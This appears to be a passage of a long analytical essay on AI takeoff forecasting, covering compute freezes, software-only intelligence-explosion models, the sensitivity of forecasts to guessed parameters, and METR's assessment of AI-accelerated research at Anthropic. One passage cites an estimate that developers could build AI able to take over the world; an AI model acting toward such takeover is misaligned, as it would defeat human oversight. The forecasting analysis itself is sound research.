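The delay also depends on what happens when the freeze ends. Suppose compute had been quadrupling every year, $\phi$ is 1, and a blockade stops deliveries for twelve months. If the factories lost the year's output and growth restarts from the frozen level, software reaches the 1,000-fold mark almost a full year late. But if the factories kept working and all the delayed chips arrive at once, it gets there only about ten days late. Most of the work towards that mark happens in the final months, when the company has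 by far the most chips, so an early shortage causes little delay if the company makes it up later. With $\phi = 0.4$ the 1,000-fold mark is closer, which leaves less time to catch up. The delay is then about nine months if growth restarts from the frozen level, and a little under three months if the delayed chips arrive at once.

Delayed data centres and lost factory output can look the same in a year's figures for installed compute. Anyone adjusting a takeoff forecast after a bad year should find out which one happened.

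### What ceilings would change

These results assume that enough extra labour can make up for scarce experiments. If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, extra labour eventually stops helping. Software growth in the example then settles at $g_K/\phi$, which is 2.5 times the growth rate of compute even with $\phi = 0.4$. No case accelerates by itself, and a freeze in compute slows growth in all of them. If a company at this ceiling stops receiving chips when its software growth is 2, growth falls within a year to 1.1 with $\phi = 0.4$ and to 0.7 with $\phi = 1$. The exception, discussed in the previous section, is when better software lets researchers learn as much from smaller experiments.

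Software efficiency must also have a physical limit, though nobody knows where it is. If that limit were 1,000 times today's efficiency, the software-only takeoff with $\phi = 0.4$ would end after two and a half years, halfway to the date when the equation's solution becomes infinite. Once software reached the limit, AI could improve only as fast as companies added chips.

A third kind of ceiling comes from software gains that grow with the size of training runs. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, in which effective compute is

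$$E = \min(S, C) \times C$$

Better software helps here only up to the level that current training runs can use. If training compute stops growing, effective compute cannot exceed $C^2$, however many good ideas automated researchers have. Unused ideas would accumulate until more chips arrived, so a surge in compute would then have an unusually large effect.

But Cunningham and his co-authors also suggest that the pattern in past gains may partly result from the growth in compute. Developers expected ever larger training runs, so they had more reason to look for methods that work best at large scale than for others. With a fixed stock of chips, automated researchers would look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university groups already do. A rapid software-only takeoff might then still be possible. I don't know of any way to test this with existing data, because no leading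 developer has worked for long without expecting more compute.

### Would progress continue without new chips today?

Researchers disagree about which of these cases is closest to the truth. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. Software has probably improved faster, which in Forethought's model means that progress would accelerate once AI systems did the research. The first systems to fully automate AI development could then lead to far more advanced ones within months, even with fixed computing power. In the forum discussion, Greenblatt gave a roughly 50% chance that a software-only takeoff is feasible, defining such a takeoff as one that raises effective compute more than 500-fold above the existing trend.

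Cunningham and colleagues ask instead how strong the feedback is now. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score across many benchmarks. In their model, progress can accelerate without growing inputs if one extra ECI point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. In a survey, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. That is probably an overestimate, but even if the entire fourfold gain came from those 16 points, each point would have raised productivity by only 9%.

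On these numbers, the feedback is a little over half as strong as it would need to be to keep software progress from slowing if compute froze today. The 15% threshold is not very secure, though, because it assumes that software efficiency and research effort both grow 3x a year. If software efficiency grows 10x a year, as Anson Ho guesses, and research effort still grows 3x, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the feedback would already be strong enough. The 9% figure is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and his co-authors think the effect of each extra point has been rising.

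Forethought's result is compatible with this one because it is about full automation, a later stage than AI that still helps people with their work. Greenblatt's estimate is also about a later stage. None of the three is based on data from a period when compute stopped growing.

### Moving chips from customers to research

The equations hold the division of compute fixed, but companies can change it. OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve customers in 2025. If a company in that position moved that half to research, its research compute would double. In the example with $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$ and full automation, this would double the pace of software progress and halve the time left in a software-only takeoff. The move could also hide a stall in compute growth for about six months, because compute growing at 4x a year doubles in that time.

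A company can move its chips from serving customers to research only once, and it would lose those customers. How much that matters depends on why compute stopped growing. If investors had lost interest, the company would need its revenue to pay for the chips it already uses. If a blockade had cut off the supply, the company might have plenty of money but be unable to buy more chips. Customers would then probably pay more for the remaining capacity, however, so the company would lose more revenue for each chip it moved to research.

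A stall might also affect only some uses of compute. If a government limited the size of training runs but not the number of chips, companies could use their remaining chips for experiments and AI workers. Training compute would stay flat while software progress sped up. A single variable $K$ can't represent this, and neither can a forecast that multiplies every use of compute by the same growth rate.

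The chip industry can reallocate too. When Greenblatt and Mallen wrote their post, AI chips accounted for about 15% of production on TSMC's most advanced lines, and most of the rest went into phones and other products. AI companies could therefore get several times as many chips by outbidding other buyers, without waiting years for a new factory. Two doublings would have brought the share to 60%, and a third would have exceeded the lines' total output. AI's share has probably risen since then, which leaves less production to reallocate.

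Greenblatt and Mallen treat this as a reason to expect fast progress even if a software-only takeoff isn't feasible. Assuming that AI that outperforms the best human experts arrives before 2040, they thought it about 60% likely that the leading developers would build AI powerful enough to take over the world before AI labour or revenue had raised chip production more than tenfold above its trend. One commenter objected that hardware and software had always grown in tandem, and saw no reason why software should start to grow faster. Greenblatt replied that his best guesses about past progress somewhat favoured a software-only takeoff, though more pessimistic assumptions weighed against it.

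### Better software that pays for more chips

Better AI also earns more money, which buys more chips. We can add this loop to the equation by supposing that 1% better software brings in enough revenue or investment for $\delta$% (delta) more compute. Progress then accelerates by itself if

$$\alpha + (\alpha+\beta)\,\delta > \phi$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$ and $\phi = 0.6$, software alone can't sustain the acceleration, but any $\delta$ above 0.1 is enough, which means a 10% improvement in software would have to pay for just over 1% more compute. With $\phi = 1$, the same improvement would have to pay for more than 5%.

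*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) analyses such loops across a whole economy. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together outweigh diminishing returns to research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research but only 5% of work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years.

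The economic loop is slower than the software loop because new data centres and chip factories take years to build. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a delay between an improvement in AI and its return as greater research productivity, which the equations in this section omit. In the software-only example, software efficiency doubles every two months by the time it has improved 1,000-fold, even though a frontier training run can take three months or more.

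The loop can also run in reverse. If a shortage of chips makes new models disappointing, companies earn less and order fewer chips. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the leading companies' funding depends more on investors' expectations than on current revenue. A loss of confidence among investors could therefore cut spending on compute long before revenue fell, and a surge of optimism could raise spending long before revenue grew.

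### A surge before automation

Compute also affects when a takeoff starts. Suppose AI systems can take over AI research once effective compute has grown 1,000-fold (an invented figure), and that software efficiency triples every year whatever happens to compute. If compute grows 4x a year, automation arrives after 2.8 years, when companies have 47 times today's compute. If compute grows 2x a year, automation arrives after 3.9 years, when companies have 14 times today's compute.

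The slower path delays automation by only about a year, but the takeoff then starts with less than a third of the chips. If compute stayed fixed after automation, a software-only takeoff that would take five years on the faster path would take more than fourteen on the slower one. Better software makes up for only a little of the difference. If software progress slowed in proportion to compute, automation would take 5.6 years, but it would arrive with 47 times today's compute, the same as on the faster path, and the takeoff would be just as fast.

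A pause in training could have the opposite effect from a chip shortage and make the takeoff faster. If companies stopped large training runs for two years while factories kept producing chips, automation would arrive later but with more chips available.

Forecasts differ on whether the automation of AI research or a slowdown in compute growth will come first. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* forecasts that compute will keep growing exponentially to 2030, while OpenAI's 2025 projections showed its growth slowing from about 2028. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, puts automation later than both dates in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). If METR is right, people will still be doing part of the research when compute growth slows, and the slowdown could delay automation further. If automation comes by 2028 instead, the takeoff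 would begin while compute was still growing fast, and for a year or two it would be hard to tell whether the takeoff depended on the added compute or on software alone.

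## How much the forecasts move with guessed parameters

Takeoff forecasts depend on numbers that nobody has measured, such as how fast good ideas run out when AI systems do the research. Modellers give each of these numbers a range and use a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the model many times with values drawn from those ranges. If takeoff lasts less than a year in 3,000 of 10,000 runs, they report a 30% chance of that. Half of the runs fall below the median, and an 80% interval leaves out the lowest tenth and the highest tenth.

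Forecasts depend on how probability is spread within a parameter's range, as well as on the range's ends. A log-uniform distribution gives equal probability to equal ratios, so in a range from 2 to 32, a value between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32. A lognormal distribution puts more of the probability near the middle of the range on a log scale.

This method combines uncertainty about several parameters well. But it can't show that a range is in the wrong place, and it treats any parameter the modeller fixes as certain. In some cases the final percentage follows almost directly from one of the guesses.

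### Where Forethought's 60% comes from

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) gives ranges for four parameters of Forethought's model. The model starts when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast.

| Parameter | Low | Median | High | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2x | 8x | 32x | Small surveys and a simple research equation |
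| Feedback strength $r$ | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | One historical estimate with five adjustments |
| Possible efficiency gains, in factors of ten | 6 | 11 | 16 | Comparison with the human brain |
| Return to parallel labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Mostly assumption |

The third range is uniform and the others are log-uniform. Davidson and Houlden convert efficiency gains into years by assuming that effective compute has recently grown tenfold a year, so 11 factors of ten are worth 11 years of progress. Their results give the chance that software alone squeezes several years of AI progress into a short time:

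| Progress, at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

They advise readers to take at most one significant figure seriously.

The one-year results depend almost entirely on the guess about the initial speed-up. That guess is a log-uniform range from 2 to 32. The model attributes half of past progress to compute, so three years of AI progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as before, and 60% of the values in the range are above 6. Ten years of progress in one year requires software to improve 20 times as fast, and 17% of the values are above 20. These percentages come from the first row of the table of parameters alone, without simulating any feedback. The full model gives similar figures, 57% and 18%, because the runs in which progress accelerates roughly cancel out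 those in which it slows down.

Feedback matters much more for the four-month results. At a constant pace, making three years of progress in four months requires an 18x speed-up, which only 21% of the values exceed. Making ten years of progress requires 60x, which is outside the range. The model's figures of 41% for three years and 12% for ten therefore depend on progress accelerating after the start.

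With every parameter at its median, software progress accelerates very little. In the model, $r$ starts at 1.2 and falls steadily as software approaches its limits, reaching 1 when software is only a sixth of the way there. Software is then improving at most about a third faster than at the start, and after that its rate of improvement falls.

The evidence for the initial speed-up is thin. Five AI researchers guessed how much such a workforce would speed up AI progress, and their answers imply about 10x for software. Their estimates of the separate sources of speed-up imply 28x. The *AI 2027* team's interviews about working with less compute give 21x, and a simple research equation gives 15x. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8x, partly because weaker AI systems may have found the easy improvements by then.

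The equation assumes that labour and experiment compute have an elasticity of substitution of 1. If scarce compute capped the speed-up at 7.6x, as in an earlier example, about half the range would be impossible.

### How r went from 1.4 to 1.2

The median for $r$ starts from an Epoch AI estimate for computer vision (software that interprets images), where efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden then make five adjustments. For each step, the last column below shows the chance that $r$ would be above 1 if they had stopped there and kept the same relative range, from a third of the median to three times the median.

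| Step | $r$ | Basis | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of computer vision | 1.4 | Historical data | 65% |
| Better training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 | Toy experiments and studies of human productivity | 97% |
| Post-training improves too | 4 | Judgement | 100% |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 | Judgement | 100% |
| The scale of hardware stops growing | 1.7 | Ratio of two published doubling times | 74% |
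| Returns get worse by 2030 | 1.2 | Guess about software's limits | 58% |

The final median is close to the starting value only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel. Leaving out just the post-training adjustment lowers the median to about 0.8 and the chance of acceleration to 41%.

The adjustment for hardware has some independent support. Davidson and Houlden multiply $r$ by 9/16, or 0.56, because efficiency doubled every 9 months by one measure and every 16 months by another that holds performance fixed. Later experiments by Gundlach and colleagues imply almost the same ratio, 0.54. But that result comes mostly from the switch to Transformers, so it is weak evidence about future discoveries.

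The estimate of software's limits involves more guesswork. Davidson and Houlden assume that the first AI system able to automate AI research takes $10^{28}$ FLOP to train, compared with about $10^{24}$ for a human brain over 30 years. They put that gap at two to six factors of ten. They then list ways learning could be more efficient than in a human, such as more data relative to the brain's size, better teaching and fewer biological constraints. Multiplied together, these add four to fourteen factors of ten. Fourteen seemed extremely high to them, and some of the gains may overlap, so they lowered the top of the range to ten.

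One variant of the model starts with today's AI, lets the speed-up build over five years, and uses a higher $r$ and three more factors of ten, since less of the progress has happened yet. These changes raise the chance of three years of progress in one year only from 56% to 59%, but they nearly double the chance of ten years of progress in one year, from 17% to 32%. Davidson and Houlden consider the result consistent with their main conclusion that such extreme progress is "somewhat unlikely".

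### From three days to five centuries

In the *AI 2027* takeoff forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland guess the length of each step directly. They assume that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. They define a superintelligent AI researcher as one whose lead over the best human researcher is twice that human's lead over the median researcher at an AI company.

| Milestone | AI's speed-up of software research | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone (80% interval) | Median date (80% interval) |
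|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5x | 15% chance of no time, otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | March 2027, assumed |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25x | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250x | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000x | | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) |

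The last step has by far the widest interval. At 250 times human speed, 2.4 years of research takes three and a half days. At 2,000 times human speed, a million years of research takes 500 years. The forecast's median date for superintelligence is April 2028, but the forecast would be compatible with almost any date after mid-2027.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the length of the first step from a list of cases. They give a 15% chance that the superhuman coder can already do everything a top researcher can, a 25% chance that people would need about two years to build new training tasks, and a 60% chance that the missing skills need either much more compute or a scientific advance, with about five years for each. They compare the scientific advance to the roughly ten years of progress in game-playing AI from AlphaGo to EfficientZero. Four forecasters at the company FutureSearch put the median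 time for this step, with AI's help, at 0.55 years, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 0.3.

*AI 2027* estimates the times for some of the later steps using values of $r$ between 1.56 and 2.77, which it worked out crudely from the time for the first step. If that time is wrong, the later ones probably are too. In a December 2025 note, Kokotajlo and Lifland defend intuitive judgement as unavoidable because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. Davidson and Houlden roughly estimate that their own model gives a 20% chance of a faster takeoff than the *AI 2027* median.

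### How much easier each doubling gets

The AI Futures Model, which replaced that forecast, has many more parameters, and its makers say that only some of their values are based on data. Three parameters most affect its forecast of when AI can do all of a company's coding: the current doubling time of the time horizon, the time horizon AI would need to do that work, and how much easier each doubling is than the last. If the third parameter is 0.9, each doubling takes 10% less progress in effective compute than the one before, and if it is 1, each takes the same amount.

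One modeller's forecast for the automation of coding moves from 2029 to 2034 if each doubling of the time horizon is as hard as the last and his other settings stay the same. It moves back to 2030 if he also uses the faster doubling time of recent models, about four months. A reader who set the difficulty parameter to 1 on the project's website got 2042. The required horizon is just as hard to settle, since nobody has tested AI on tasks that take a person decades. One modeller requires a horizon of about 125 years, which another considers far too long. Going from 3 years to 125 takes another 5.4 doublings, which is almost two years at four months each.

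The same parameter also changes the length of the takeoff, even though it describes progress before the takeoff starts. Changing it from 0.9 to 1 lengthens the period from automated coding to superintelligence from 2.7 years to more than four. To find out why, one of the modellers delayed automated coding until about 2040 in two ways, by making doublings almost equally hard and by starting from a longer doubling time. The takeoff lasted four years and two months both times. He thinks this is because the model projects slower growth in compute by then, so a later takeoff gets fewer new chips. The guess about a benchmark trend therefore affects the speed of takeoff mainly through the projected growth of compute, which is also a guess.

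After coding is automated, the most influential parameter is how quickly AI's research taste improves. In the median case, research taste doubles 0.248 times for each doubling of effective compute, while the parameter for ideas getting harder to find is 0.315. The ratio is 0.79, which would be $r$ if research taste were the only thing improving. Each doubling of AI's speed-up of research would then take about 20% longer than the last. Raising 0.248 by just over a quarter would make each doubling shorter than the last, as happens in 38% of the simulations. The modellers based the 0.248 on how quickly AI has passed through the range of human ability at other tasks.

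Changes to the equations have moved the forecast more than new data has. With median parameter values, the superhuman coder arrives in January 2027 in the older *AI 2027* model and in December 2031 in the new one. The modellers attribute about one year of this delay to new parameter values, one to slower growth in compute and staff, and one to including experiment compute. They attribute the other two to partial automation having a smaller effect in the new model, partly because the old one did not properly account for diminishing returns. The new model gives only a 9% chance that the superhuman coder arrives before the old model's median date.

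### A curve that reaches infinity

Some of these problems came to light in 2025, when a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym went through the code of the older timelines model. Both of its forecasters gave about 40% weight to a curve on which the time horizon starts at 15 minutes, first doubles in 4.5 months, and then takes 10% less time for each doubling. The total time for infinitely many doublings is finite:

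$$4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + \dots = \frac{4.5}{1-0.9} = 45 \text{ months}$$

The horizon therefore becomes infinite less than four years after the start, whatever its initial value. The forecasters built this infinity into the trend and then added AI's effect on research separately. The software-only takeoff equation in the previous section also reaches infinity on a fixed date, but its infinity results from an explicit feedback loop.

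Going from a 15-minute horizon to one of ten working years takes about 16 doublings, or 37 months on this curve. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter, takes 52 doublings but only 45 months. With a constant doubling time, the lower starting point would add more than 13 years instead of eight months. When a reader ran the full simulation from 15 nanoseconds, the most common arrival date for the superhuman coder was still around mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

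The physicist also objected that the forecasters had given no range for the 10%, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model. When he ran the model backwards, it implied that AI had already made research about two thirds faster than in 2022, whereas one of the forecasters had estimated 3% to 30%. He also found that a widely shared graph of the forecast had not come from the model.

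His most general objection was that the data can't determine the shape of the curve. He found two curves that fit METR's measurements about equally well. By 2030, one reaches infinity, while the other gives a horizon of a few months.

One of the forecasters had checked the critique for factual errors before it was published. He withdrew one of his arguments for the curve, gave the 10% a range in an updated version, and plotted real simulation runs, which showed that the shared graph was unrepresentative. But the team kept the accelerating trend. If an AI system eventually does better than people at tasks of every length, its time horizon is infinite by one natural definition, and steady doubling would never reach infinity. This is a reasonable argument that the trend will bend upwards at some point, but it doesn't show when.

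A former professional forecaster of emerging technologies offered a different defense of the project. He ranked *AI 2027* and its supporting documents in the top 1% of the reports he had seen in his field. He considered such reports useful for exploring which assumptions lead to which outcomes, and said that people who simply believe the conclusions tend to do badly. He also thought that tying a model more closely to scarce data could make it worse than one with clearly marked assumptions.

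I think this defence works for planners who change the inputs themselves. A company could use the AI Futures Model to find out which measurements would change its plans most, even if it didn't trust the dates. The defence works less well for the shared graph, because readers couldn't see which assumptions had produced it.

### Estimates from 0.1 to 2.8

Forecasters also disagree about how strong the feedback is. Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, argued in September 2026 that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues concluded the same month that it is not yet strong enough but seems to be strengthening. The estimates fit on a rough common scale, where a strength above 1 means that progress accelerates even if inputs don't grow.

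| Estimate | Strength of the feedback | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Naam | 0.1 to 0.2 | Today's AI |
| Cunningham and colleagues | About 0.6 | Today's AI |
| AI Futures Model | 0.79 | Full automation, research taste only |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) | Full automation |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | 1.56 to 2.77 | Full automation |

Cunningham and colleagues' 0.6 is the ratio of the 9% figure to the 15% figure in the previous section. It is also the product of $r$, which is 1 under their assumed growth rates, and the percentage by which research effort rises when software becomes 1% more efficient.

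Davidson and Houlden assume that second number is 1, because in their model AI does all the research and the AI workforce grows in proportion to software efficiency. That assumption accounts for most of the gap between 0.6 and 1.2, and the rest comes from their higher $r$. With Cunningham and colleagues' $r$, full automation would give a strength of exactly 1.

Even an $r$ of 1 is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues measure growth in research effort by averaging the growth of researchers, experiment compute and compute for AI workers, weighted by spending, but they have no data on compute for AI workers. If researchers take a third of the budget and grow 2.5x a year, while experiment compute takes the rest and grows 3.3x, research effort grows 3x. If a tenth of the budget went to AI workers, with the rest split as before, and their compute grew 100-fold in a year (invented figures), effort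 would grow 4.3x and $r$ would fall to about 0.76. In a note on the paper (METR 2026), its co-authors at METR call the calibration "very loose". They consider the effect of better AI on algorithmic progress the most uncertain part, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Naam's estimate is between a sixth and a third of Cunningham and colleagues', although both are about today's AI. Error in the productivity gains that AI company staff report could by itself explain a difference that large. Anthropic's staff reported that their productivity had risen fourfold. If it had really risen by a factor of 1.25 to 1.56, Cunningham and colleagues' method would give Naam's estimate of 0.1 to 0.2.

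Naam cites OpenAI data that make a small effect more plausible. On research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. Their horizon at 80% success was about 15 minutes in July 2026, whereas *AI 2027* projected about 11 hours for coding tasks. Naam acknowledges that the tasks aren't comparable. People may also step in to save time when the model would eventually have succeeded. Still, a 44-fold gap is a good reason not to use benchmark horizons directly in a takeoff model.

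Naam also thinks that full automation wouldn't solve the problem. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, published in October, he argues that running many AI agents in parallel solves problems faster, but increases the difficulty of the problems they can solve by much less than takeoff models assume. This bears on the return to parallel research effort. Davidson and Houlden's central values treat a doubling of that effort as worth $2^{0.6}$, or about 1.5 times as much progress. If copies of one AI system duplicated each other's work enough to lower this exponent to 0.3, and ideas got harder to find at the same rate, $r$ would fall from 1.2 to 0.6. But there are few experiments with large groups of agents, as Naam acknowledges, and solving harder problems isn't the only way to contribute to research.

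*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a further sign of diminishing returns, an estimate by economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That alone doesn't rule out a software-only takeoff, because Davidson and Houlden assume it too. Such a takeoff depends on whether the AI workforce grows fast enough to compensate.

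The time between generations of AI could also slow a takeoff, even if $r$ is above 1. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) presents this delay as a neglected parameter and finds that growth towards infinity on a fixed date is harder to achieve than economics-inspired models suggest. At Davidson and Houlden's median speed-up, software would double every 11 days, so about eight doublings would happen during a three-month training run. In one variant of their model, they use some of the software gains to shorten training, and the results barely change. But that variant sets no minimum length for training runs.

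## How to tell what caused a speed-up

Many parameters in a takeoff model describe how much AI speeds up AI research. Data from a speed-up at a real company could replace some of the guesses about them, but only if the modeller knows what caused the speed-up. Suppose a company's models improve twice as fast as usual for a year. The year's benchmark scores could look the same under three different causes, each with different implications for later progress. If the company was adding chips faster than before, the pace will last only as long as it keeps adding them that fast. If its researchers found one very good method, progress will return to its old pace after the models have gained from it. If AI systems did more of the research, the improved models could speed up further research, and the pace could hold or rise.

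### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR tried to separate these causes at Anthropic by examining the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and published its assessment on 5 November. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, the compute used for different kinds of training, measures of algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys and spending on AI agents. It also held about 15 interviews with key staff. The blogger Zvi quotes much of the assessment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves itself).

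On the main measure, AECI (Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index), the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press) quotes METR's comparison that one year brought as much progress on benchmarks as the two years from October 2023. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised by 1.3x or 3x.

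The speed-up ratio depends on the earlier pace as much as on the recent one. METR gets 1.4x instead of 1.9x when it includes all developers' models, and it lists an unusually slow start at Anthropic as a reason its estimate could be too high. According to figures Anthropic published in April, its old trend was about 15.5 points a year, and 1.9 times that is about 29 points. If the old trend had been 21 points a year, the same 29 points would be a speed-up of only 1.4x.

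METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), though METR calls that number very uncertain. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, everything else alone would have raised the pace to 1.2x. Anthropic would then be about 1.7 times as fast as it would be if AI helped no more than it did before October 2025. If the pace has instead risen to METR's 1.3x or 3x, that factor would be 1.2 or 2.1, respectively.

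METR also found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. This may be the assessment's most useful finding for takeoff models, many of which disagree about experiment compute, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

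Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that what drives the speed-up is commercially sensitive and that revealing it would help other developers go faster. So outsiders can see that the scores rose faster, but they have to trust METR about why.

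METR thinks that other causes played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since then. For AI to explain 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, either the total speed-up must have grown a lot during the year or the other causes must have faded as AI's help increased. Both are possible, but readers can't tell from a single growth rate for the whole year whether one cause took over from another, so they have to trust METR on this point in particular. Infobae reports that researchers at METR and Anthropic are unsure how to interpret some of the redacted evidence.

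Anthropic's estimates have risen quickly. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research, not AI assistance. In September it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. It estimated a speed-up of 1.5x or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and 1.7x in a later card for Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate of 1.9x is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October.

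Anyone relying only on released models would therefore have been several months behind. According to METR, even Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Doubling overall progress would require a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves, and Cotra (2026) works out how much larger in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra is at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version.

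| What speeds up | By how much | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Overall progress | 2x | METR's estimate is right |
| Software progress | 2x to 3x | Training compute grows at its old pace |
| Research labour, at the start | 4x to 9x | Labour and experiment compute matter equally |
| Research labour, after several months | about 10x | Ideas get harder to find, and faster progress uses them up sooner |

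The first step is growth accounting. If software provided a share $s$ of past progress and compute's contribution hasn't changed, software has to improve $m$ times as fast to double the total:

$$s\,m + (1-s) = 2, \quad \text{so} \quad m = 1 + \frac{1}{s}$$

$m$ is 3 if software's share was half, and 2.5 if it was two thirds. Cotra also calculates 2.5x to 3x, but widens the range to 2x to 3x because AI may not have caused the whole acceleration.

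The answer changes a lot if software gains depend on the scale of training runs. In the earlier example with $\gamma = 0.4$, new methods and data accounted for only a factor of 1.6 in the yearly tripling. They would have to improve about seven times as fast to double the pace of overall progress.

Cotra's second step uses the research equation with an exponent of 0.5 for labour, so the labour multiplier is the square of the software multiplier. If the exponent were one third, a software multiplier of 2x to 3x would require 8x to 27x the labour. If labour and compute were harder to substitute for each other, with $\rho = -0.5$ and equal weights, a software multiplier of 2x would require 6x the labour, and 3x would require 42x. In the example with $\gamma = 0.4$, squaring the sevenfold speed-up gives a labour multiplier of almost 50x.

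The third step depends on how long the acceleration has lasted. Suppose software efficiency used to triple each year and has grown twice as fast for six months, so it is now 1.7 times ahead of its old path. With $\phi = 0.75$, ideas are now 1.5 times as hard to find as they would have been on that path. Making up for this takes 2.3 times the labour, which raises the 4x from the second step to 9x. If software had grown three times as fast, the second step would give 9x, and the third would raise it to 47x. Cotra's figure of about 10x is at the low end of what these values imply, and she says the true number could be substantially higher or lower.

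Uncertainty about the first row of the table matters at least as much. If software's share was half, the second step gives a labour speed-up of 2.6x when overall progress is 1.3 times as fast as before, and 25x when it is 3 times as fast. METR considers both ends of that range plausible, so we can't tell from its assessment alone whether AI has made Anthropic's researchers somewhat faster or has transformed their work.

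Cotra's 10x is also more demanding than having ten times as many researchers. It is as if everyone at Anthropic could do ten days of thinking, reading, talking and typing in one. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have got the same acceleration by hiring more people, however many it hired.

She concludes that Anthropic has already crossed a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more capable models. The threshold is met when progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The two positions are close, and a baseline slightly higher than METR's would be enough to explain the difference.

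### Do researchers really have ten times the labour?

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to her own figure of 10x, but METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

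METR had already made similar complaints in its review of Anthropic's February risk report (METR, 2026). It concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it, which METR now thinks is happening.

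Many people who report a large productivity gain from AI may not realise how much they are claiming. In April, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, on one straightforward reading, Anthropic would be just as happy to keep its AI tools as to have every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour without any AI. The post says it is very unlikely that the tools were that useful.

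Even if the polls were accurate, researchers would disagree about what they imply for the company's progress. In April, Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall pace would take an uplift of about 40x, roughly ten times the 4x it had observed. Cotra's estimate is about 10x. Ryan Greenblatt estimated that 4x would already make overall progress 1.75 times as fast, which implies that about 5.6x would double it. If each relationship is a power law, 12x the labour gives an overall speed-up of 1.6x by Anthropic's estimate, 2.1x by Cotra's and 2.7x by Greenblatt's. All three are within METR's range of 1.3x to 3x. *My picture of the present in AI* had earlier estimated that engineers working 1.6 times as fast sped up overall progress by about 1.15x, which gives almost the same relationship as Cotra's.

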